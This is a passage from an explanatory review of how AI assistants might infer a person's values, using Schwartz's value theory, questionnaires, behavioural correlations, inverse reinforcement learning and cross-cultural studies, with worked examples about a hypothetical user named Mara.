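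Koo and colleagues do not treat the profile from any one relationship as a person's true profile or even a rough estimate of it. They had participants fill in the PVQ but did not use it to grade the system. A user's history with an AI assistant also records just one relationship, often a narrow one. If Mara uses an assistant only to prepare for meetings, their conversations will show a good deal about how she values achievement and very little about how she values benevolence, which matters more to her.

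### Is a questionnaire a fair standard?

A program that disagrees with a questionnaire is not necessarily wrong. Some of Yun and colleagues' participants had misunderstood items, and one woman hesitated over an item about a "secure and stable" country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Another participant thought people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves. Centring corrects for a general habit of giving high or low answers, but not for misread questions.

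Random error in the answers also limits how well any program can do. If a program knew exactly how much a value mattered to each person, its correlation with their questionnaire scores would still be no higher than this:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the questionnaire)

The limit is about 0.75 for the 21-item PVQ, using Schwartz's average reliability of 0.57, and 0.88 for the 57-item version, which has a reliability of 0.77. For independent thought in Yun and colleagues' group, where consistency was only 0.18, the limit is 0.42. The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because the items are deliberately varied. Unreliable questionnaires cannot explain why the word counts reached only 0.07 or 0.12. They may explain much of the model's failure on independent thought, but not its failure on face, where people's answers were quite consistent.

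There is also good reason to give self-reports special weight, because values in Schwartz's sense are goals, and people usually know more about their own goals than a chat log shows. One woman rated caring for nature 5 but accepted the model's score of 2 as fair, because she was doing little for the cause. Her inaction is some evidence about her priorities, but she may lack time or money, or may not know what would help. In that case, a low score would reflect what she has managed to do rather than what she cares about.

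Asking people afterwards whether the model was right is a worse standard than the questionnaire, because by then they have read a fluent argument for the model's answer. If the man who had never mentioned national security could revise his 5, the model would appear more accurate because it had changed his mind. Thirteen of the 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but Yun and colleagues note that such judgements measure how people perceive the model, not how accurate it is. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by recording people's opinions before showing them any results.

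Researchers can also compare a questionnaire with a program by testing which better predicts something that neither was given. Boyd and colleagues did this using participants' accounts of their past week, and concluded that people's own words predicted behaviour better than the survey did. But the same people wrote both the accounts and the values essays, and someone who writes about church in one is likely to mention it in the other. A stricter test would need a record of what people did that does not depend on how they describe themselves.

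## Can a person's values be inferred from what they choose and do?

Actions can be better evidence of a person's values than conversation, since someone who never mentions tradition may still go to church every Sunday. But people also act on a manager's orders or take the only option they can afford, and one act can serve many values. A system that infers values from actions therefore needs to account for how closely values and actions are related and what else could explain an act.

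### How closely do values and actions match?

In 2003 the psychologists Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz chose acts that should each mainly express one value and asked people how often they did them. Each set of acts correlated most strongly with the expected value. The correlations were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for benevolence, security, achievement and conformity. Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social norms weakened the correlations. If an office expects everyone to help new colleagues, people who care little about benevolence will help too, so their priorities can't be inferred from their helpfulness.

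These acts were likely to show a link because the researchers had picked them for that purpose. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, started instead from a ready-made list of 209 everyday acts. In Poland, 703 people reported how often they had done each act in the past year, then filled in the 57-item PVQ about two weeks later. The table shows the strongest correlation for some of the nineteen values, calculated from centred scores and adjusted for age and gender.

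| Value | Act with the strongest link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Following a religious programme on radio or television | 0.37 |
| Self-direction: thought | Buying a book | 0.32 |
| Power: resources | Reading the Bible or another sacred text | −0.28 |
| Hedonism | Getting drunk | 0.26 |
| Universalism: nature | Changing a habit to reduce harm to the environment | 0.25 |
| Universalism: tolerance | Cleaning the house | 0.16 |
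| Benevolence: caring | Reading a book about fashion | −0.15 |

Even a correlation of 0.37 means that tradition accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in how often people followed religious programmes. With so many acts on the list, each value's strongest correlation would be about 0.1 by chance alone, and the correlations in the last two rows are not much higher. This is partly because the list included few acts from work or study and no acts of cooperation or conflict with other people, where achievement and benevolence usually show.

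Several acts together are more informative than one. When Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts most closely linked to each value, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 and averaged 0.32. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the ten acts and to test them.

Some acts are linked to values an observer wouldn't guess. Giving money to charity seems to express benevolence or universalism, but it correlated at −0.01 with both kinds of benevolence and at 0.05 with concern for all people. Its strongest correlations, both 0.13, were with tradition and the security of society. Most participants were Catholic, so some may have given because their church asked them to. An act can also seem unrelated to any value, even if it matters a great deal to the people who do it, because it serves opposite values in different people and the correlations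 cancel out.

In a second study, Skimina and colleagues reused the 13,873 everyday acts that people had reported for the team's 2018 test of the value circle. Participants said that someone else or their circumstances had imposed 31 percent of the acts. The researchers excluded these when they looked for the acts that express each value, because they assumed that imposed acts don't reflect a person's own values. A system that only observes someone's behaviour can't exclude them, because behaviour alone doesn't show which acts were imposed.

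Both studies relied on people's own reports of what they did, a weakness that phone and web records avoid. In 2019, Kyriaki Kalimeri and colleagues used the browsing histories and smartphone use of 7,633 people in the United States to predict their answers to questionnaires, including one about Schwartz's values. Their models predicted demographic characteristics well but values less accurately. Someone may visit a bank's website every day because they enjoy their wealth or because they are worried about the rent, and a researcher can't tell which from a log of the visits.

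### Working backwards from actions to goals

Correlations describe groups, but an assistant has to explain one person's behaviour. One method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. If a driver regularly takes a slow road along the coast, a reward for pleasant views explains this better than a reward for speed.

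Many reward functions usually fit the same choices. Suppose someone always takes the first of three options. Any function that gives the first option the highest reward explains this equally well, so the choices don't show which of the other two the person prefers.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by starting from a short list of values. Their program first learns what each value means in a particular field, then how much weight one person gives to each.

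In their example, drivers care about efficiency, which depends on travel time, and sustainability, which depends on fuel. To learn these meanings, the program receives pairs of routes, each with a number for how much better the first route serves one value:

y = exp(score of route 1) ÷ (exp(score of route 1) + exp(score of route 2))

Here exp(x) is the exponential function. A result of 0.5 means that the routes serve the value equally well, and a result near 1 means that the first serves it much better. Suppose a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and a motorway route scores −2.1. The comparison gives 0.57, slightly in favour of the city centre. For sustainability, the scores are −2.0 and −1.2, which gives 0.31 and favours the motorway. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce the comparison results it is given. In practice, people could supply these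 results by rating how well each route serves each value.

The second step uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one driver's weights. The program starts with trial weights and calculates how a driver with those weights would behave. It then compares how often the simulated driver and the real one make each turn, and changes the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the two behave as similarly as possible.

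An observer can learn little about the weights from a single choice. In the example, the driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The weighted total is 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 for the city centre and 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway, which is slower but cleaner. This choice shows only that efficiency has less than about 73 percent of the total weight. An observer who concluded that sustainability mattered more to the driver would be wrong.

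### What the simulations showed

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, whose true weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning building weighed professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk to themselves). The program learned what the two values meant from 10,000 comparisons, then recovered the weights of six firefighters to within 0.002.

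The other simulation used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai, and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned to choose exactly the same routes as each driver, but it didn't always find the true weights. The table shows five of the ten drivers, and its last column shows how often the learned and true weights ranked two random routes the same way.

| True weights: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Learned weights | Agreement on random routes |
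|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability, but the program gives it a weight of 0.148. This error occurs because cars on the faster roads also use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry often takes the same route as one who wants to save fuel. Watching the driver make more trips on the same roads would not correct it. The error does little harm while the system only recommends routes in this part of Shanghai, but it could matter if the system used the same weights to recommend a car.

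The tests were easier than real life in two ways. The simulated people chose by the same weighted sum the program assumed, and considered anything else only to break a tie. The program was also given each person's complete rule for choosing, whereas a real system would have to work from a limited number of observed actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how far the results apply to real data.

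Applying the method to Schwartz's values would also take a lot of work. Travel time is easy to measure, but someone would have to compare how well many actions serve benevolence, and do so separately for work, family life and shopping. The method also assumes that people broadly agree on what a value means in each field, which may not be true in a multicultural society.

### From one person to a society

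A single person rarely makes enough similar choices to reveal how much weight they give each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by sorting people into groups with similar weights and learning one set of weights for each group. More groups can represent individuals better, while fewer groups give a simpler picture of the society. The researchers applied the method to real train travel data from Switzerland, where 388 people had each made nine choices between routes. Grouping these travellers can give the method hundreds of choices from which to learn each set of weights, instead of only nine.

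The researchers also examined whether the learned weights depended on the purpose of a trip, such as business or shopping. The same person may pay for the fastest train to a meeting but take the cheapest one to the shops, so weights that varied with purpose would reflect the type of trip as much as the traveller.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sequences of actions, again with simulated people. The program puts each person in the group whose weights best predict their preferences, then recalculates every group's weights, and repeats both steps. During learning, it also gives the simulated people new courses of action to compare.

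One test had 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, and the program usually sorted them into four groups. On comparisons the program had not used, the group's weights matched a person's preference 96.8 percent of the time on average. The other test had 28 drivers who weighed reaching their destination against comfort and the safety of pedestrians. They had 14 different sets of weights, but the program sorted them into only four to six groups, and the average match was 90.8 percent. With an earlier version that included no new questions, the figures were 91.5 percent for the firefighters and 77.1 percent for the drivers.

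A group's weights can be wrong for an individual member. This matters more for a personal assistant than for a transport planner, who may need only five groups of drivers. If the assistant put Mara in a group of people who love independence and don't mind risk, it would underestimate her concern for security.

### Goals or mistakes?

The methods so far assume that people choose what best suits their values. Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning allow for mistakes but treat them as random, whereas real mistakes often follow a pattern. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A program that inferred the buyers' preferences from those prices alone would get them wrong.

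Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine whether a program could learn people's goals and their mistakes at the same time. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns those wants into actions:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

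The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the goals from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, because for any goal, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. The proof holds even if the observer can predict everything the person will do. In the Shanghai simulation, roads on which speed and fuel use were not correlated could have distinguished the two values. But no new situation can distinguish goals from mistakes if the observer knows nothing about how the person reasons.

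An obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Suppose Mara spends most of her free time looking after her family. The table shows five explanations that fit everything she does.

| What Mara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
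| Her family's welfare | Sensibly, with some ordinary human mistakes |
| The opposite of her family's welfare | By getting every decision backwards |
| Nothing | By doing what she does, whatever her goals |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does in each situation | As badly as possible |

Only the first explanation is plausible, but it is not the simplest. The second is about as simple, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner. The last three are simpler, because they need little more than a description of Mara's behaviour, while the first also needs a great deal of information about the size of each of her biases. A program looking for the simplest explanation could therefore conclude that she wants nothing, and it could not tell whether she loves her family or feels the opposite.

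Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the plausible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so this claim is less certain than the basic theorem. It also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because someone could invent a language in which the plausible explanation was very short. To do so, however, they would already have to know which explanation was plausible.

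People judge one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some too, because it cannot learn them from observation alone. They think a few such assumptions, with enough data, might be enough to infer a person's goals.

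### How far does a list of values help?

A fixed list of values is an assumption of this kind. A system that explains Mara's behaviour with Schwartz's ten values will not infer that she wants nothing, or that her only goal is to do whatever she does. If it also rules out negative weights, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, it can't infer that she wants to harm her family.

But Schwartz's list of values doesn't describe how Mara makes decisions. If she takes a management job, she may want power, or she may want more time with her family and have badly misjudged the hours. Both goals are on the list. To infer which one she wants, the system needs a rough model of which mistakes people make and how often.

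The list can also cause errors. In the earlier example, Mara always flies because trains make her sick. A system that can explain her choice only by her values will have to attribute it to one of them, such as hedonism. A safer system would allow for reasons other than values, including illness, lack of money and other people's demands.

### One choice, two explanations

A system can avoid settling on one explanation too early by giving each a probability. Suppose that, before Mara chooses between her two job offers, a system thinks it 20 percent likely that power mainly guides her and 80 percent likely that benevolence does. She then takes job A, the senior management post, which is also well paid. The system expected this with a probability of 0.8 if she was led by power and 0.3 if she was led by benevolence. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of power:

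(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 40%

Power is now twice as likely as before, but benevolence is still the better explanation. Then the system learns that Mara supports a parent who can't work. A benevolent person in that position has a good reason to take the higher salary, so the system raises its second figure from 0.3 to 0.7:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.16 ÷ 0.72 = about 22%

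Mara's choice of job is now almost no evidence that she values power, because she would probably have taken the job whether or not she did. If the system also counted her support for her parent as a sign of benevolence, the probability that she values power would fall further.

Without this fact, more observations would make the system more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose Mara makes three such choices, all because of her parent, and the system treats each as separate evidence. It would put the probability of power at about 83 percent using the original figures, compared with about 27 percent using the corrected ones. Because the three choices have a common cause, they are much weaker evidence than three unrelated choices would be.

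The result also depends on the 0.8 and 0.3, which are assumptions about how people with different values behave. The correlations in the Polish study suggest that such differences in behaviour are usually small. Because the system considers only two explanations, any evidence against benevolence counts as evidence for power, even if Mara's real motive is self-direction or security.

### Combining choices with reasons

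The easiest way to find out about Mara's parent is to ask her why she took the job. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studies how to combine people's choices with the reasons they give. It uses a 2020 survey in which the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted 1,376 people about its energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices in writing, and 876 of them gave a total of 3,229 reasons.

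A person's choice and the reason they give for it can suggest different values. For example, someone may support a subsidy for solar panels, which experts associate with sustainability, but write only about saving money. Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating how a participant ranked the values involved. One used only the choices, another only the reasons, and three combined them, giving priority to the reasons when the two conflicted.

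"Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System" infers people's values from their choices and from the reasons they give for them. When the two conflict, the method gives priority to the stated reasons. This priority is based on an idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that someone who values privacy, for example, will treat a threat to their privacy as a reason for or against an action. If people think about their values before choosing, those values should appear in their explanations. Addressing the conflicts brought the estimates closer to the judgements of human evaluators.

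A conflict can arise because the program has misread the participant's explanation, in which case the participant can correct the error. It can also arise because the participant believes the policy serves a different value from the one experts had in mind, or because they don't act on their beliefs. In such cases, Liscio and colleagues suggest inviting the participant to think again, then change their choice or add to their explanation.

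Asking everyone would take too much of people's time, so Liscio and colleagues designed a program that first selects the participants whose choices and reasons differ most. To test it, they used the correct labels for those participants' explanations in place of real replies. These labels helped train the part of the program that recognises values in text. Selecting participants this way did not work substantially better than standard ways of choosing which texts to label, such as picking those the program classifies with the least confidence. The test could not show how real people would answer the questions or whether they would change their minds.

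Giving priority to people's stated reasons is also a normative assumption, and it can be wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions rather than deliberation. If so, people may work out their explanations afterwards. They may also prefer a respectable reason to the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with details as minor as the order of the questions. A system that asked Mara about job A should therefore treat her answer as strong evidence, but still notice if she later turns down better-paid work that would have helped her parent more.

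## Does a general value profile show what matters to someone in a particular situation?

Even if a system has Mara's value profile exactly right, it still has to work out her situated priority, the order in which she ranks values in the case at hand. Her profile puts self-direction a full point above security, but when her landlord gives her notice, a safe place to live may matter more to her than anything else. Her profile gives the weights for a sum like the one for her two job offers, but how her options affect each value depends on the situation.

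### Testing profiles on concrete questions

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares people's general value profiles with their priorities on concrete questions. Its dataset, Re3Culture, covers 924 people: 210 from China, 186 each from Japan and South Korea, and 342 from Singapore. They gave 6,402 answers to 4,219 questions, such as whether neighbours should press one another to keep the air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Participants answered only questions they rated as realistic, and as important and distinctive in their own culture.

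Each participant first filled in the 21-item PVQ. Then, for each question, they picked the values that mattered to their judgement from a list of up to about a dozen, adding any that were missing. The list used everyday phrases such as "ensuring long-term financial security", because most participants did not know Schwartz's terms. Participants then ranked their chosen values and wrote an answer guided by the ranking.

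To compare the rankings with the PVQ, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a language model, assign each phrase to the closest of Schwartz's ten values. The value behind the top-ranked phrase got 2 points and the others got 1. For every pair of values with unequal points, they then checked whether the person's PVQ scores gave the same order, leaving out pairs tied on the PVQ.

Suppose Mara is deciding whether to leave a steady job for a more interesting one. She ranks financial security first, then making her own life choices, then supporting people through hard times. Security gets 2 points, and self-direction and benevolence get 1 each. Her PVQ scores for self-direction and benevolence are both higher than her score for security, so her profile orders both pairs incorrectly. If she had ranked making her own life choices first, the profile would have ordered self-direction and security correctly.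 The pair of self-direction and benevolence would not have counted, because her PVQ scores for them are equal.

Across the dataset, people's own profiles ordered the pairs correctly about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Profiles from participants with very different PVQ scores did worse, so the questionnaire does seem to carry some information about what matters to people in particular situations. But a profile very different from someone's own is often unusual in general, so part of the 3-point advantage over guessing may come from describing a typical person, as with Yun and colleagues' rank correlation. Comparing how well each participant's own profile and the average profile order the pairs would show how much.

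The test also measures only whether the profile predicts which of the chosen values came first, because every value below the top one gets the same single point. Mara's low score for power might correctly predict that she would seldom choose power, but the test doesn't measure that.

Assigning phrases to Schwartz's values could also lower the figure. GPT-5.4 had to choose one value for each phrase, and some phrases fit two. "Balancing personal autonomy with group harmony" involves both self-direction and conformity, which are on opposite sides of the value circle. If a wrong assignment turns a comparison into a coin toss, it pulls the result towards 50 percent:

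observed accuracy = 50% + (1 − share of spoiled comparisons) × (true accuracy − 50%)

If a third of the comparisons were spoiled in this way, the true accuracy would be 54.5 percent. 85 percent of them would have to be spoiled for the true accuracy to be 70 percent. The low reliability of the 21-item PVQ adds more random error. These errors probably hide some of the link between profiles and priorities in particular situations, but they would have to be very large to hide a strong link.

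### How priorities change with the topic

When Yao and colleagues averaged people's rankings by topic, conformity received more weight than self-direction on questions about law, rights and social justice (20.1 percent versus 15.3 percent). On questions about personal life choices, self-direction received more weight than conformity (36.1 percent versus 11.5 percent).

Part of this reversal comes from the questions. The list of values on offer changed from question to question, and a question about obeying a law brings up rules no matter who answers it. The averages therefore don't show that each person reversed their priorities, but they do show why a system that applied one fixed order of values to every topic would often be wrong.

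Rankings were most alike when they came from people of the same culture answering questions on the same topic. Changing the topic affected the rankings more than changing the culture did. A system might therefore reuse what Mara said about one family matter for another, but would have less reason to apply it to a dispute at work.

A person's country is a poor substitute for asking them about their values. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 points on average, nearly as much as countries differed from each other (0.354). Participants' own values differed from the values they thought their community held. Language models told to answer as a member of a culture usually gave answers closer to what people believed their community valued than to what people valued themselves. The models' answers also matched those of adults under 45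 better than those of older adults, and varied less than real people's answers did.

The questions participants chose also differed between countries. Participants in Singapore chose questions about religion and about politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average, and those in China chose questions about family 1.3 points more often. A test built around one country's concerns could miss situations that people elsewhere see as involving their values.

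### Why answers and ratings hide priorities

A system could try to infer what matters to a person in a particular situation from the answers they prefer. To test this, Yao and colleagues used PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people from many countries rated language models' replies and explained their ratings. They selected conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most, and had GPT-5.4 classify the explanations in 775 of them.

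| Reason for preferring a reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual content | 29.5% |
| Good writing | 17.4% |
| Several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

Users could give several reasons or none of these. In the quarter of cases where the preferred and rejected replies differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4 percent of explanations mentioned values. People don't always name the values that influence them. For example, someone who praises a reply for covering several viewpoints may do so because they value tolerance. The influence of values could therefore be larger than 11.4 percent. But a system that treated every rating as support for the values in the preferred reply would often infer a moral commitment when the user just liked a useful, accurate answer.

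People can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Two participants in Singapore said that neighbours should decide for themselves how to use air conditioning in a heatwave. One put freedom of choice first, while the other put educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second. If the heatwave led to a power shortage, the two might well disagree. Another two participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, one for the sake of accuracy and the other mainly for public safety and order. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations and did not report how common they are.

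Asking people to rank their reasons avoids this ambiguity. A language model judged that participants' answers fitted their listed values in 95.3 percent of cases. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5 percent, so the order of the values was related to the answer. However, agreement was high partly because the instructions told participants to follow their rankings and reviewers sent back answers that did not.

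### Values for one subject

The predictions may also be weak because Schwartz's values are too broad for concrete decisions. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compares them with context-specific values, which people define for one subject only. In its method, Axies, people read from a collection of written opinions, and a program shows each reader opinions that differ as much as possible from those already seen. The readers note the values they find, then meet to merge their notes into one list.

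Two groups of three researchers applied the method to 59,461 Dutch opinions on easing Covid restrictions and 3,221 on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân. The Covid lists included mental health and economic security, and the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence.

Two policy experts then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated the values made for each subject well above Schwartz's. 72 crowdworkers also labelled samples of 100 opinions on each subject. They applied these context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed about them more, although agreement was low for every list. With Schwartz's list, only two values reached even fair agreement. The crowdworkers rated his definitions about as clear as those of the Covid values and clearer than those of the energy values, so unclear definitions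 don't explain the weaker agreement on his list.

The test favoured the new lists because its opinions came from the same collections as the lists. The two experts were graduate students, so the study is weak evidence of what policymakers need. Above all, Liscio and colleagues did not test whether someone's context-specific values predict their choices better than their Schwartz profile does.

The comparison does show that a broad value can hide important detail. In the energy opinions, universalism and self-direction each overlapped with several context-specific values. A list of values made for energy policy can separate protecting the climate from protecting the landscape, while universalism covers both. But making such a list took each researcher about three hours, and the two groups' lists were not identical. That effort is reasonable for a public consultation, but not for every question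 Mara asks an assistant.

### The same value in different acts

People who define a value the same way may still connect it with different acts. Psychologists call the concrete examples that people associate with a value its instantiations. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 items from Schwartz's survey, and about 30 to 40 people per country answered for most of them.

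Few examples were common even within one country. Among the people who answered about a given value, at least half gave the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India. Some differences between countries were large. For instance, 62 percent of the Brazilians connected protecting the environment with putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. Comparisons with India are less certain, though, because the Indian answers were often short and hard to interpret, possibly because participants had to write in English.

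In a second study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students matched acts to the values they served. As a group, the Brazilians matched 94 of 138 acts to the intended value, and the British 110 of 137. People could usually recognise an example of a value even if their compatriots did not tend to think of it. One exception was "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84 percent of the Brazilians matched to self-discipline and 83 percent of the British matched to freedom. Schwartz places self-discipline under conformity and freedom under self-direction, which are on opposite sides of his value circle.

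A person's beliefs about an act can even reverse the effect of a value. Caring about nature will draw Mara towards electric cars if she thinks they are good for the environment, but put her off them if she thinks that making their batteries does more harm than petrol. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* with 1,724 people, who completed the 57-item PVQ and read about three decisions, seeing one of three descriptions of each.

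The table shows how much people's attitude to the act, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point for the value.

| Value and decision | Description in line with the value | Neutral description | Description against the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (concern): hiring an immigrant | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.32 |
| Security (personal): sharing a stranger's car | +0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
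| Conformity (rules): taking a training course | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

In the first decision, the favourable description said the applicant had faced discrimination, and the unfavourable one mentioned accusations of sexual harassment. People who cared more about justice for everyone were more willing to hire the applicant who had faced discrimination and less willing to hire the one accused of harassment. People who valued safety were wary of the shared ride even when it was described neutrally, presumably because they already thought riding with strangers was risky.

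The descriptions changed more than one belief at a time, and their effect on the link between values and responses was modest, explaining at most about 6 percent of the variation left after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Even so, the reversals mean that a system with an exact measure of how much Mara values safety can still wrongly predict whether she will accept a lift if it has no information about how safe she thinks the lift is.

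### Predicting averages and predicting decisions

Studies that use value profiles to predict survey opinions have been more encouraging. In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) sorted 54,763 people in the European Social Survey into 100 groups with similar PVQ scores, and added the average profiles of 28 countries. For each of these 128 profiles, they trained a copy of LLaMA 7B, an early language model, to answer as someone with those values would. They then gave each copy survey questions on trust, well-being, politics and democracy, and compared its answers with those of the real group or country.

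With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's mean squared error was 0.099. The same model without the training, given only the profile and definitions of the values, had an error of 0.137. Training helped, but a mean squared error of 0.099 is equivalent to missing by about 0.31, almost a third of the scale. Every program in the comparison received a profile, so the result doesn't show how much the profile helped. Kang and colleagues also tested predictions of everyday behaviour, but they scored them against the group's value scores, not against a record of what anyone did.

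More recent work deals with individuals. In 2025 experiments by Sorensen and colleagues, written descriptions of people's values contained more information about how those people would rate new material than demographic details did. But these descriptions drew on people's earlier ratings of similar material, so they were closer to context-specific values than to a general questionnaire. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses PVQ profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans. A system that adapts to such profiles also has to work out which values a request involves.

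Better predictions for averages are compatible with Re3Culture's 53 percent. A single decision depends on many things besides values, such as money, mood, other people and what the person believes about the options. Over many decisions, some of these influences cancel out, while the person's values keep pushing in the same direction. Let r be the correlation between a value and one decision, and c the average correlation between the decisions themselves:

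correlation with the average of n decisions = r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Suppose r is 0.1. If scores for the value and leanings on a decision both follow a bell curve, a program can use whether someone's score is above average to guess correctly which way they lean on one decision about 53 percent of the time. If the value is the only thing 100 decisions have in common, c is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the correlation between the value and the average of those decisions is 0.71. The program would then guess the person's overall leaning correctly about 75 percent of the time.

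Besides a shared value, influences such as a low income or a strict employer affect many real decisions in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove them. If c is 0.05, the correlation with the average falls to 0.41 and the program is right about 63 percent of the time. Skimina and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since sets of ten acts were more closely linked to values than single acts usually were.

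Averaging over people has a similar effect. Suppose 55 percent of people who prize security support a new police power, compared with 45 percent of everyone else. A pollster who knows this can forecast support among 10,000 people who prize security to within about one percentage point, but an assistant that assumes any one of them supports the power will be wrong 45 percent of the time. Mara's assistant has the same problem when it advises her on a single job or journey, because good guesses about other people don't correct a bad guess about her.

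## Is Schwartz's list the right one to build in?

A value profile may also predict decisions poorly because Schwartz's values are the wrong ones to measure. A designer who builds them into an assistant assumes that they mean roughly the same thing to users everywhere and that the list leaves out nothing important. Psychologists have tested the first assumption much more thoroughly than the second.

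### The test in 49 cultural groups

In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed the answers of 53,472 people to the 57-item PVQ. Local researchers collected the data in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020, mostly from convenience samples. When Schwartz and Cieciuch gave each group equal weight and mapped the correlations, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the order the theory predicts. There are so many possible orders that chance cannot explain this match.

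They then compared each group's map with the average map, after rotating it to match as closely as possible:

congruence = sum of (x × y) ÷ √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

Here x is a value's position along one dimension of the group's map, and y is its position on the average map. A perfect match scores 1, and Schwartz and Cieciuch counted scores above 0.90 as good matches. All 49 groups scored above 0.90 on the dimension that separates personal goals from social ones. On the dimension that separates growth from self-protection, 40 groups did, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85, a clear mismatch.

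The questionnaire matters as well as the theory. The average congruence was only 0.525 in an earlier analysis of the ten basic values, which used the Schwartz Value Survey and 53 samples of teachers. It was 0.953 with the 57-item PVQ.

Most of the nineteen values were measured reasonably reliably, with an average reliability of 0.70. Fifteen had reliabilities above 0.60 in at least 41 groups. The table shows the other four.

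| Value | Average reliability | Groups above 0.60, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | 0.65 | 35 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 27 |
| Security: personal | 0.58 | 16 |
| Humility | 0.47 | 4 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that a few similar questions cannot capture humility, which combines self-restraint with putting others first. The four higher-order values were much more reliable, averaging 0.84. A designer therefore has to choose between more reliable scores and more detailed ones.

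The study found that, for most values, the relationship between the value and the questions used to measure it was much the same everywhere. A researcher can therefore ask whether valuing tradition goes with the same opinions in Finland as in Vietnam. Comparing the two countries' average scores is riskier, because people who care equally about tradition may give different answers in different places. So a score above the Finnish average is not enough reason for an assistant to tell a Vietnamese user that they are unusually traditional.

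### Blurred neighbours and poorer fit

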